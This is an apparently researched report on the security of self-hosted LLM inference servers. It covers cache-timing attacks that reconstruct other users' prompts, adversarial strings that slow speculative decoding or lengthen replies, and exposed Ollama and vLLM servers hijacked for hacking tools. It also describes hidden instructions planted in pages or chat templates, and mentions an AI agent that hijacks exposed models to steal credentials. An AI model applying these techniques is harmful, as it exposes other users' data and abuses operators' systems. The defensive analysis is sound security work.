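A user who can only send ordinary requests can sometimes discover what other users have sent, and can slow the server down for them. The leak comes mainly from prefix caching, which lets one user's request reuse calculations done for another's. It doesn't require a dishonest supplier, unlike the batch backdoors that copy one user's reply to another. On most small servers, the operator can prevent the leak by giving each user a separate cache, with a modest loss of efficiency, but vLLM doesn't do this by default.

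### How a cache reveals what someone sent

The cached keys and values for a token depend on every token before it, so two requests can share them only up to the first point where their texts differ. When a request arrives, the engine searches the cache for the longest match to the start of its text, loads the stored keys and values for that part, and computes only the rest. The first output token therefore arrives sooner when the match is longer.

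For a model with N parameters on a GPU that does C operations per second, computing n uncached tokens takes at least about

2 × N × n / C

seconds. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate 0.045 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU, compared with 0.00035 milliseconds to load the same token's values from the cache. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored in 4 bits, they put the cost of computing a token at about 0.45 milliseconds.

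Suppose a company runs the larger model, and an employee wants to know whether a colleague is working on a particular contract. The employee sends the server a copy of the contract, which is 2,000 tokens long. If everything else takes 0.1 seconds, the employee can tell from the delay before the first token.

| What the colleague sent earlier | Tokens left to compute | Delay before the first token |
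|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar | 2,000 | 1.0 seconds |
| A version that differs from halfway through | 1,000 | 0.55 seconds |
| The same contract | Almost none | 0.1 seconds |

The employee gets only one clean measurement, because their own request puts the contract in the cache. To repeat the test, they have to wait for the engine to delete the cached copy or push it out by filling the memory with other text.

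An attacker without a copy of the text can try to reconstruct it from the beginning by guessing one token at a time and checking whether the match got longer. This is much harder because one token changes the delay by less than half a millisecond.

### How well the attacks work

Song and colleagues tried to recover a chatbot's confidential system prompt. They used SGLang 0.3.0 and assumed a stable local network. With one timing per guess, they correctly identified 88% of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of uncached tokens as cached. With ten timings per guess, those rates improved to 99% and 0.3%.

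The attacker also had a large collection of similar system prompts, and used it to train a model that suggested likely next tokens. The attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy. Each token took about 111 requests, because the attack needed roughly 5.6 guesses per token and timed each guess ten times, with a comparison request each time. But even on the more successful half of 200 prompts, it recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens before running out of good guesses. The longest recovery was 81 tokens.

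A system prompt is also an unusually easy target because an attacker can put it back in the cache at any time by using the chatbot, which makes the chatbot send the prompt again. The attacker can't do this with another user's one-off message.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, describe PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies, instead of their delay, to check guesses about another user's prompt. One of SGLang's scheduling policies serves waiting requests with the longest cached opening first. If the attacker keeps the queue full, the reply to a correct guess comes back before the replies to wrong ones. Using order should make the attack less sensitive to network noise, but they tested it only locally, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100.

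The table shows how many guesses PromptPeek needed, depending on what the attacker already knew. The ranges cover three collections of prompts.

| Attacker's knowledge | Guesses per token | Guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | 126 to 212 | 1,502 to 4,843 |
| The template, but not what the user typed into it | 50 to 132 | 948 to 3,115 |
| What the user typed, but not the template | 18 to 59 | 1,298 to 4,641 |

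These figures leave out the requests that keep the queue full, so the real traffic would be much heavier and easier to notice. They are also averages, and the number of guesses varied widely between tokens. More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but without background knowledge, the attacker needed 4,093 guesses to find the first part of the word "Frankish".

Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate with no prior knowledge, but that figure includes partial recoveries. In the collection with the most irregular prompts, the attack fully recovered only 56 of 180. Partial recovery can still be damaging, because a template puts the private details in known places. For one health template, 60 guesses were enough to find a user's sex, age, weight and height.

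Checking whether another user has submitted a known document is easier than either kind of reconstruction, and it has worked over the internet. Song and colleagues built a summarising application on DeepSeek's commercial service, and all its users shared one account. By timing replies to documents of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, they could tell with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-positive rate which ones another user had submitted.

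Some operators add a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. The resulting leak is easier to detect, because a stored answer arrives in milliseconds and a fresh one can take seconds. With five probes, Song and colleagues detected 95.4% of requests linking a specific person to a specific illness. They also wrongly flagged 15.2% of requests that named the same person with a different illness, so an attacker could easily draw a false conclusion about someone.

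### Which servers leak most

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured when cached and uncached requests are easy to tell apart by response time. The difference grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared text, and was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. It shrinks on faster GPUs and disappears when the server is busy, because time spent waiting in the queue hides the time saved by caching.

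A company that runs a 70-billion-parameter model for a few dozen employees is more exposed than its size suggests, because its server is often idle and its users are on the same local network.

The risk also depends on the inference engine. SGLang can match a cached opening token by token, whereas vLLM matches whole blocks, commonly of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to guess an entire block correctly to see any change. When Song and colleagues required SGLang to match at least four tokens, the share of tokens recovered fell from 91.5% to 49.0% and the number of requests needed roughly doubled. Larger blocks give little protection against an attacker who has the whole document, or who knows a template and needs only a name.

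### Defences and what they cost

The most reliable defence is to stop requests from reusing each other's cached values, but then the server has to recompute a long conversation with every message. Giving each user a separate cache avoids that recomputation and prevents only reuse between users. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

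Three schemes from 2026 try to recover that loss:

- **CacheSolidarity** lets users share an opening until a second user reuses it. After that, users can't follow anyone else's text beyond that point, so an attacker can't try one name after another.
- **Mirage**, by Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. By default, it allows one. It then delays every reply after that opening to look like a slow uncached one, while the GPU carries on with other work.
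- **Isonomy**, by Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, treats every request as separate, even when two come from the same account. If a request benefits from someone else's cached text, the system holds the reply until it would have been ready without that help.

| Defence | What can still leak | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| CacheSolidarity | A correct first guess, or a secret at the very start of a prompt; about 4% of prompts | Within 5% to 10% of full sharing on average |
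| Mirage | One guess per user after each sensitive opening | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolated caches |
| Isonomy | A small timing difference | 98.4% of the throughput of full sharing, compared with 94.5% for separate caches per account |

Sun and Xiao measure leakage as an advantage ε, where an attacker who sees one reply can tell a cached text from an uncached one with probability (1 + ε)/2. Isonomy cut ε from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. This lowers the attacker's success rate from as much as 99% to at most about 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

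A single free guess is harmless if the secret is a long password, but not if the attacker already has the text. The employee with the contract needs only one request. So does someone choosing between two possible diagnoses, because ruling out one confirms the other. Mirage can be set to allow no free guesses. CacheSolidarity blocks the contract test only if other users have already shared the text that comes before the contract, such as a common system prompt.

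Isonomy has no such gap, but it was designed for large clusters. It assumes that users can't detect each other's work through delays to their own unrelated requests, and it doesn't cover machines that both process prompts and write replies. A small server usually has one engine that does both jobs and holds all users' requests in the same queue.

A small operator is probably better off giving each user a separate cache. With a 2,000-token system prompt on the 70-billion-parameter model, the reply to each user's first message would start about 0.9 seconds later. After that, the user's messages could reuse the cached prompt while it remained in memory.

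### Setting it up in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM does not separate users' caches by default, according to Pennas and colleagues. Its developers added the cache salt after the disclosure of this leak as a security vulnerability, CVE-2025-46570, and *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) dates the feature to version 0.9. SGLang also lets a client restrict reuse, according to Sun and Xiao. In both engines, upgrading is not enough, because something still has to set the restriction on each request.

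The operator's proxy is the best place to set the cache salt, because it can attach a different secret salt for each user and overwrite any value the user supplies. If the choice is left to users, those who don't know about the setting will continue to share a cache.

A separate salt for each user doesn't hide the application's system prompt from a user who can also send requests directly to the engine under the same salt. That user can test guesses against the copy that the application stored for them. The operator should block direct requests or give those requests a different salt.

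Sun and Xiao point out a similar problem with AI agents. An agent that reads a hostile web page may follow hidden instructions to probe other requests made with the same key. An operator who gives agents access to private data may therefore want a separate salt for each task.

SGLang operators should also check their scheduling policy. PromptPeek exploits a policy that Wu and colleagues describe as the default in the version they studied, but defaults can change between releases. Wu and colleagues suggest favouring a request only when it matches several more cached tokens than other requests do, which would force an attacker to guess all of those tokens at once.

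### What speculative decoding gives away

With speculative decoding, the speed of a reply depends on how well the draft model predicts its text. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts them all, one pass of the large model yields five tokens, the four proposed plus one of its own. If it rejects the first, the pass yields only one. At 30 milliseconds per pass, 100 tokens of predictable text would take 0.6 seconds, and 100 tokens of unpredictable text would take 3 seconds.

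Someone who can watch the encrypted traffic can see the timing of a reply without reading its words. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) cites work by Carlini and Nasr showing that such timing can leak information about users' queries, and work by Wei and colleagues showing that it can identify particular queries. In systems that draft text by copying from a store of existing text, the timing can also reveal what the store contains. An ordinary user could learn this by timing the replies they receive, so operators shouldn't draft from confidential documents that some users aren't allowed to read.

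Even without speculative decoding, streaming one token per packet reveals the length of each token. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a study by Weiss and colleagues that used packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of commercial assistants' responses and infer the topic of 55%. A cache salt doesn't prevent this leak or the one from speculative decoding. Sending text in fixed-size batches at regular intervals would hide much of the pattern but delay the reply.

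### Slowing the server through draft rejections

Exact speculative decoding preserves the large model's output, unlike the lossy versions that weaken refusals, but it doesn't guarantee a speedup. An attacker can add a short string to a prompt to make the draft model propose tokens the large model will reject. The attacker can also put the string in a document or web page that another user asks the model to summarise.

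Jones and colleagues tested this attack on seven kinds of speculative decoding and three tasks. Depending on the task, it reduced the speed-up by 12.2% to 36.8% under greedy decoding, so each token took about 14% to 58% longer. In the worst case, the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. With random sampling, some attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. The attack also made the answers worse, and preserving their quality removed most of the slowdown.

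Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, report a stealthier slowdown on school maths problems. Their string raised the average time per answer from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. On programming problems, the same string made answers take 141.8% longer and reduced the share of correct programs from 82.9% to 68.3%. The speed per token fell by only 30.5%, so much of the delay must have come from longer answers.

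In *Mistletoe*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) also try to keep the answer intact by searching only for changes that barely affect the large model's own probabilities. They report large slowdowns with little change in output quality.

All three attacks are built using full access to the models' weights. Keeping weights private would protect many closed services, but anyone can download an open-weight model and, often, its draft model. An attacker who knows which pair a server runs can prepare the string on their own hardware.

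The possible damage is limited, because a server that rejects every draft mostly just loses the benefit of drafting. An operator can limit it further by switching a request back to ordinary decoding when its acceptance rate stays low.

### Provoking very long replies

Long outputs are a bigger threat because they can multiply the server's work many times over. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds text that makes a reasoning model start its output with self-doubt and keep going back over its reasoning. The version with access to the weights made replies up to 31.5 times as long on a set of maths problems, and a version that only queries the model reached 18.5 times. On a local server with an Nvidia A800 GPU, extreme cases exhausted the GPU and stopped the service.

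A user who can set every vLLM request field doesn't need such a prompt, because they can set a long minimum length or turn off stopping at the model's end marker. An operator should block those fields first and then cap the reply length. If a normal answer is 300 tokens, a 31.5-fold increase would produce 9,450 tokens, but a cap of 2,000 would hold the reply to less than seven times the normal length. However, a low cap also cuts off legitimate reasoning on hard problems.

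A cap on reply length doesn't stop attacks that cause draft rejection, which increases the computation needed for each token. Jones and colleagues note that these attacks can multiply the effect of attacks that lengthen replies. A length cap also doesn't prevent one user from sending hundreds of requests at once. Operators therefore need to limit each user's simultaneous requests and total GPU time too. Those limits would also slow PromptPeek.

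Most published slowdown figures are for the attacked requests themselves. Wang and colleagues argue that other users in the same batch would also wait longer. This is likely on a busy server, but how much longer they wait will depend on the operator's spare capacity.

### What differs on a closed service

Closed services use the same optimisations and have had the same leaks. *From Models to Services* describes an audit of 17 commercial providers by Gu and colleagues in late 2024, which found prompt caching at eight and cache sharing between users at seven. Providers have since restricted this sharing. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI now shares cached prompts only within an organisation, and Anthropic only within a workspace.

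Scale gives these services some further protection. Sun and Xiao sent requests to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found no sign that a user could detect another user's long prompt from delays in their own request, though this has worked on laboratory servers. A large provider also spreads requests over many machines, so an attacker's guess may never reach the machine that holds the victim's text.

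A small operator has neither protection unless they set up separate caches themselves, and a leak may be easier to trace to a person when the server has only five users. But the operator probably knows all five, can log who sends thousands of near-identical requests, and can turn off prefix caching if the server has capacity to spare.

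## How do attackers reach and misuse inference servers?

An attacker can usually just connect to an exposed inference server, because the operator has made it listen on a public address without requiring a password. Most visitors only look at what the server offers. Some use the model at the operator's expense, including to control hacking tools, and some try to take over the machine through flaws in its software.

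### How a local tool becomes a public service

A server's bind address determines which network connections it accepts. With 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect. With 0.0.0.0, the server accepts connections through every network interface on the machine. If one of those interfaces faces the internet and no firewall blocks the port, anyone can connect.

Ollama binds to 127.0.0.1 by default, according to its FAQ, and the operator can change that with one environment variable, often to use the model from a second computer. Ollama doesn't ask for a password, so only the default bind address keeps strangers out. Once the operator changes it, anyone who can reach the server can list, run and copy the models and add new ones.

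Docker, a program that runs software in containers, can also expose a server without the operator noticing. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's Docker example makes the port reachable from other machines. Docker also routes this traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so an operator who blocked the port in ufw may wrongly believe it is closed. Publishing the port only on the loopback address avoids the problem, provided Docker is up to date.

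A proxy helps only if it checks who is calling. Ollama's sample configuration for nginx, a popular proxy, forwards requests without requiring a login, so an operator who copies it has to add one.

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that Ollama users have asked for built-in authentication since October 2023. In 2024, Ollama's founder turned down a working contribution to add it and recommended a proxy instead. LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed services, calls this negligence and compares it to the early history of databases such as MongoDB. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 open MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. MongoDB later changed its defaults.

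The comparison with MongoDB is partly unfair, because MongoDB's old default accepted outside connections and Ollama's does not. LeakIX's better argument is that Ollama lacks a second safeguard. Since 2016, the Redis database has refused outside connections unless the operator explicitly configures them, whereas Ollama doesn't even display a warning when it starts listening on every interface.

LiteLLM, a gateway that relays requests to many models, has riskier defaults. Zenity Labs reports that it listens on all interfaces and checks keys only if the operator has set a master key. Many operators also keep the placeholder key from the documentation, and attackers try it.

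### What vLLM's API key covers

vLLM leaves both the host address and the API key unset by default, so an operator should set both. The table shows which of the server's routes, the paths that callers use for different functions, the key protects.

| Function | Routes that need the key | Routes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | `/v1/chat/completions`, `/v1/completions`, `/v1/responses`, `/v1/messages` | `/invocations` |
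| Scoring and classifying | `/v1/score`, `/v1/rerank` | `/score`, `/rerank`, `/classify`, `/pooling` |
| Changing the model | `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, if enabled | `/update_weights` |
| Controlling the server | None listed | `/pause`, `/resume`, `/abort_requests` |
| Getting information | `/v1/models` | `/version`, `/load`, `/health` |

An attacker without the key can run the model through `/invocations`, which uses the same inference functions as the protected routes, or stop it for everyone through `/pause`. vLLM's security page lists `/inference/v1/generate` as protected but later includes it among the routes that bypass the key. Operators who have enabled that route should test whether it answers a request without a key.

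In older versions of vLLM, callers could use even the protected routes without the configured API key. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), published in June, describes the flaw, which affected vLLM from version 0.3.0 and was fixed in 0.22.0.

The proxy that strips prefills and attaches cache salts can also close these gaps if it checks callers itself and forwards only requests to the routes the application needs. The firewall should block every other port, including the one for vLLM's gRPC interface, which is off by default and has no authentication or encryption.

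Callers with a valid key can still misuse the server. A request can include the web address of an image for the server to download. Unless the operator restricts the allowed domains, a caller could make the server contact an internal machine that the caller can't reach directly. By default, a caller can also ask for up to 16,384 separate replies in a single request. vLLM's developers suggest a limit of 64 or 128 for a public server.

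### How many servers are exposed?

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ more than twentyfold. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys, which scans the whole internet, reports the largest count. The security company Rapid7 found far fewer in November 2026, according to Cornelißen. insecurestack's report *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* gives a figure between the two, taken from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

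| Source | When | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Ollama hosts seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers with no authentication | 12,269 |
| Rapid7 (reported by Cornelißen) | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

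Much of the difference comes from how long each scan lasted. SentinelLABS's total is cumulative, so a server that was open for one afternoon counts as much as one that was open throughout the scan. About 36% of the hosts, or 63,000, appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

If N servers are open at any moment, and each stays open for L days before another takes its place, a scan lasting T days will find about

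N × (1 + T / L)

servers. With 7,000 open at a time and an average stay of 12 days, a 293-day scan would find about 178,000. Home internet connections can inflate the total further. If a scanner identifies hosts by their addresses, a home server whose address changes every week will look like a new host each time.

Duration explains only part of the difference. SentinelLABS made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If it recorded each host once a day, that many were open on an average day, more than three times Rapid7's count. The rest of the difference probably comes from what each scan included. LeakIX's count, for example, leaves out servers that are reachable but require a login at a proxy. Scanners may also check different ports or treat decoy servers differently, and some operators may have closed their servers between the scans.

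These counts therefore can't show whether exposure is rising or falling. Even repeating the same search can mislead. Cisco's researchers found 1,139 Ollama servers on Shodan in September 2025, and insecurestack found over 25,000 with the same query seven months later. Part of that increase probably came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama.

Censys's own repeated count is better evidence of growth, but it includes software other than inference engines. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. Of those, 113,926 ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Censys notes that an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable or compromised.

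Attackers looking for free computing power can use only servers that are open now, so the Rapid7 and LeakIX figures better show how many are available to them. The cumulative figure is a better indication of how many operators leave a server open at some point, though servers that change addresses may inflate it.

### What visitors do

Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it examined, or 54.8%. It checked only the lists of installed models, which also show models that strangers download or create. On 3,091 servers, a model's name looked like a marker left to show that the server accepted commands. On 1,817, a model had come from an IP address instead of a normal model library. Some servers had more than one of these signs.

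The 54.8% doesn't measure how many servers attackers had taken over. A marker shows that someone could change the model list, but not that they did anything else, and the owners may have added some of the entries themselves. The figure can also miss unauthorized use, because a stranger who only sends prompts leaves nothing in the list, and one who adds a model can delete it afterwards.

On 55 servers, the entries contained disguised paths to sensitive files, such as password files and cloud credentials. These paths are evidence of attempted theft, but Rapid7 couldn't tell whether any attempt succeeded.

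Honeypots, decoy servers that record everything they receive, show more clearly what visitors want. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys posing as open LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. Over four weeks from late October, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours.

| Activity | Share of requests | Addresses |
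|---|---|---|
| Checking models, versions and server health | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looking for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacking other software | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Using the model | 5.8% | 630 |
| Jailbreaking or extracting prompts | 1.8% | 32 |
| Probing for tool servers | 1.4% | 2,161 |
| Tampering with models or administration | 0.7% | 342 |

Lenhard's company sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in showing that abuse is common, but these figures are fairly modest. Only about 6% of addresses sent a generation request to a model. One person can use many addresses, so the table doesn't show how many people were involved.

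Most of these visitors seem to have had little interest in overcoming refusals, since there were few jailbreaks. A stranger with access to Ollama's management functions may not need a jailbreak, because they can load an uncensored model onto the server. Some operators have already removed the safeguards themselves. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

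Some visitors tried to replace the model the decoy was serving. On a real server, this could be worse than stealing computing power, because the attacker would control the replies sent to legitimate users. If one of those users ran an agent, the attacker could alter its tool calls to attack the user's machine.

### Hijacked models in hacking tools

In 2024, the security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen cloud credentials to run paid models at someone else's expense. Attackers can use an open Ollama server without stealing credentials.

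*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how someone connected an automated hacking tool to a misconfigured Ollama server that Sysdig could observe. The tool used the server's model to identify a target's software, match it to known vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and look for passwords on any machine it broke into. It ran for about eight and a half hours on 12 June 2026 and returned two days later.

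The tool had requested seven models by name, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama can't run. Clark concludes that its owner had switched it from a paid service to a free server. One of the open-weight models it requested was an abliterated version of Llama 3.3 70B, so this attacker did care about refusals.

All the targets were on private networks, and the attacker had set up the named applications for practice. Clark says the owner's intentions are unclear and could be legitimate, though using someone else's server without permission is still illegal. The case shows that an open server can support the development of a hacking tool, but not that the tool harmed anyone.

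Zenity Labs caught three apparently unrelated intruders on its honeypots between March and May 2026. The activity with reported dates took place on 19 and 20 March. One intruder tried to use the model to attack the live website of a French auction house, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Another sent definitions for 150 hacking tools without naming a target. The third connected a coding agent to a LiteLLM gateway that accepted a placeholder key, and gave it instructions designed to suppress refusals.

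*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk on exposed servers, because more than 48% of the hosts it observed advertised support for tool calls. That figure probably overstates the danger to the operators' own systems, since a model can support tool calls without the server being connected to any tools. In the Zenity cases, the intruders supplied the tool definitions, so the operator's model would choose an action and the intruders' software would carry it out. The danger to the operator is much greater if an exposed application connects the model to internal documents or systems.

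An operator who logs requests has a good chance of noticing this kind of abuse, because the server keeps no memory between calls and the intruder's software has to resend its instructions and tool definitions with each request. But Ollama doesn't log requests by default, according to LeakIX, and Clark points out that people who leave a server open usually aren't watching it. They may notice only that the GPU is unusually busy.

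### Flaws in the server software

A stranger who can use the model usually needs a flaw in the software to take control of the machine it runs on. Authentication can keep strangers from reaching such flaws, but it doesn't remove them.

Some flaws are in the channels that machines use to exchange messages when they share a model too large for one machine. OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (April 2025) describes a vLLM messaging channel that the main machine opened on all its network interfaces. Anyone who could reach the channel's port could connect unless a firewall blocked them. The channel was open on every deployment with several machines, even those that never used it.

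vLLM's internal messaging is unsafe to expose even after an update. vLLM's developers still describe all communication between machines as insecure by default. PyTorch, the library that handles much of this communication, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections without authenticating the sender. PyTorch can also open a port on all network interfaces even when the model runs on a single machine. The operator has to put these connections on an isolated network or block outside access to them with a firewall.

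Another kind of flaw arises when an engine doesn't properly check the files it downloads or loads. An Ollama model comes with a manifest that identifies each of its parts by a digest, a string computed from the part's contents. Older versions of Ollama didn't check that the digest had the right form, so a malicious model library could supply a file path instead and make Ollama write a file elsewhere on the machine. An attacker could use this to run code. The consequences are worse in Docker, where Ollama usually runs with full administrator rights inside the container.

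Ollama 0.1.34 fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-37032 or "Probllama", but about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers LeakIX found in February 2026 were still running vulnerable versions. A more recent flaw, CVE-2026-7482, lets strangers read parts of the server's memory on versions before 0.17.1, according to Cornelißen. Operators therefore need version 0.17.1 or later to be protected against both.

vLLM has a similar weakness in its cache directories, where it stores compiled models and other files for reuse. It loads these files without verifying them, and some of the formats can run code. An operator who copies a cache from an untrusted source, or lets other people write to the directory, may be giving them control of the server.

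A web page can also reach a server that is closed to the internet. A browser normally prevents a page from reading data from other sites, and it identifies each site by its domain name. In DNS rebinding, an attacker waits until their page has loaded, then points their domain name at the address of a machine on the victim's network. The browser sends the page's requests to that machine but still treats them as requests to the attacker's site. A firewall that blocks outside connections doesn't stop this, because the requests come from the victim's own browser.

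*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports an example that Oasis Security disclosed in August 2026. Ollama checks where browser requests come from, but rebinding defeats the check when Ollama listens on an address other than loopback. NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running AI agents, exposed Ollama in this way on Windows. A malicious page could then use all of Ollama's functions. By changing a model's chat template, it could plant hidden instructions, like those a malicious supplier can add, that remain after the victim closes the page.

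Anyone using NemoClaw with Ollama on Windows should check Nvidia's advisory on CVE-2026-65105 for a fixed version. In the meantime, limiting Ollama to the loopback address should restore its protection, though this may stop NemoClaw from connecting.

### Checking an exposed server

An operator can check whether a server is open to the internet by trying to reach it from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. A failed attempt on one address doesn't prove the server is closed, because it may still be reachable through another port, a domain name, a tunnel or IPv6.

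The operator should then compare the installed models with those the team remembers adding. Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised if nobody can explain a model. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server, saving the logs and model list, replacing every password and key stored on it, and reinstalling it from scratch. Deleting the unknown model isn't enough, since whoever added it may have done other things.

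Cornelißen also found that about 79% of the open servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud instead of on the server. If the owner has signed in, a stranger may be able to use that account at the owner's expense. Rapid7 sent no prompts to the models, so it doesn't know how many of these servers were signed in. Operators who need only local models can turn the cloud features off.

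Limiting outgoing connections also helps. If the server can contact only the model libraries it needs, an intruder can't make it download a model from an address they control.

### Renting a host moves the risk

A company can avoid most of this work by paying a third-party host to run an open-weight model. The host secures the ports and updates the engine, but the company has to trust the host with its data. Fireworks, a host with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026.

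Fireworks discovered the first of its October breaches on 6 October. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated criminal group stole account and billing information, as well as secrets (the keys and tokens that give people and programs access to a system). Greig doesn't report how the group got in, and nothing in the article suggests that an inference setting was to blame.

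The second breach began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the attackers used the provider to reach those machines and run their own workload. They gained access to internal data, billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed data belonging to Notion's customers. A break-in at a cloud provider three companies away could therefore affect those customers. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks, deleted its data there and stopped using Fireworks to serve open-weight models.

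Fireworks linked its breaches to the wider series of attacks described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). In those attacks, criminals mainly sought tokens and credentials that would let them use models or resell access to them. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and the total reached $1 million at some organisations. A stranger on a self-hosted server can waste only that machine's computing power, unless the server is connected to a paid account. A stolen key for a rented service can cost the customer much more, so the customer needs a spending limit and a quick way to cancel the key.

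A hosting company has security staff and can investigate a breach and notify its customers. A person who leaves an Ollama server open at home may never find out that someone else used it. The Fireworks breaches therefore don't show that renting is less safe than self-hosting.

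## Do safety tests cover the settings that operators use?

Safety tests mostly do not cover the settings that operators use. A typical test uses one set of settings, which the tester chose for convenience or because the developer recommends it.

A published safety score gives the share of harmful requests that a model refuses under the tester's configuration (template, sampling values, precision and engine). Operators need the refusal rate under their own configuration. The two rates may be close or, as with Qwen2.5 7B and its 4-bit cache, far apart. Operators can't tell which from the published score alone.

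### What large safety tests hold fixed

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Apart from one test that needs varied answers, they used a temperature of 0, capped replies at 2,048 tokens and sent each prompt once. They served the open-weight models with vLLM and reached the closed ones through commercial services, leaving the providers' filters on.

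The researchers sent each prompt once to imitate a user who asks once. That suits a study of accidental harm, but it reveals little about the risk from a user who keeps retrying a refused request. The token cap could also cut off a reasoning model before its final answer.

Li and colleagues' study of 32 open-weight models instead used the sampling values that each developer suggests, or vLLM's defaults. They kept these values fixed, reasoning that most requests use them. This approach is closer to ordinary use, although about a third of the vLLM temperatures in the GitHub study were 0.

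They did vary reasoning on models that can switch it off. On SorryBench, a test set that includes many jailbreaks, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe responses to 7.0% of requests with reasoning off and 21.9% with it on. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, which counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. When only final answers were counted, the rate with reasoning on was 13.3%, still nearly double the rate with it off. GLM-4.5-Air's rate fell from 14.9% to 12.3% when reasoning was turned on, so testing a model in one mode doesn't show how safe it is in the other.

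Most safety tests also use short prompts, while many operators give a model long documents. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* compares short and long prompts for harmful requests split into fragments. On the hardest version, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 93% of the time with no surrounding text, 48% with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text and 37% with 64,000. When the request appeared whole, the model still responded safely 98% of the time at 64,000 tokens, so a test with plain requests would have missed the problem. However, long contexts improved Qwen3-Next Thinking's rate of safe responses to the fragmented requests from 29% to 64%.

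### Settings that come from the agent software

When a model works as an agent, a program called a harness gives it instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, with up to five harnesses each, on 212 software tasks that contain a danger. In one task, the description of a tool includes an instruction to send secret credentials to that tool. Automatic checks of files and logs then establish whether the agent caused the harm.

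The harness also determines some of the inference settings. Only Mini-SWE-agent ever sent a temperature. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi left it out, so the server's default applied. As a result, Qwen3.8-27B ran at a temperature of 0.6 in Mini-SWE-agent and 1.0 in the other four.

The table shows how often two open-weight models caused harm in at least one of four runs. It counts only tasks whose harmless version the model completed every time, to avoid mistaking a lack of ability for safety.

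| Harness | Temperature sent | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | 0 for GLM-5.3, 0.6 for Qwen | 28.4% | 47.8% |
| Claude Code | None | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| OpenCode | None | 44.2% | 46.9% |
| Pi | None | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Codex | None | 77.0% | 51.9% |

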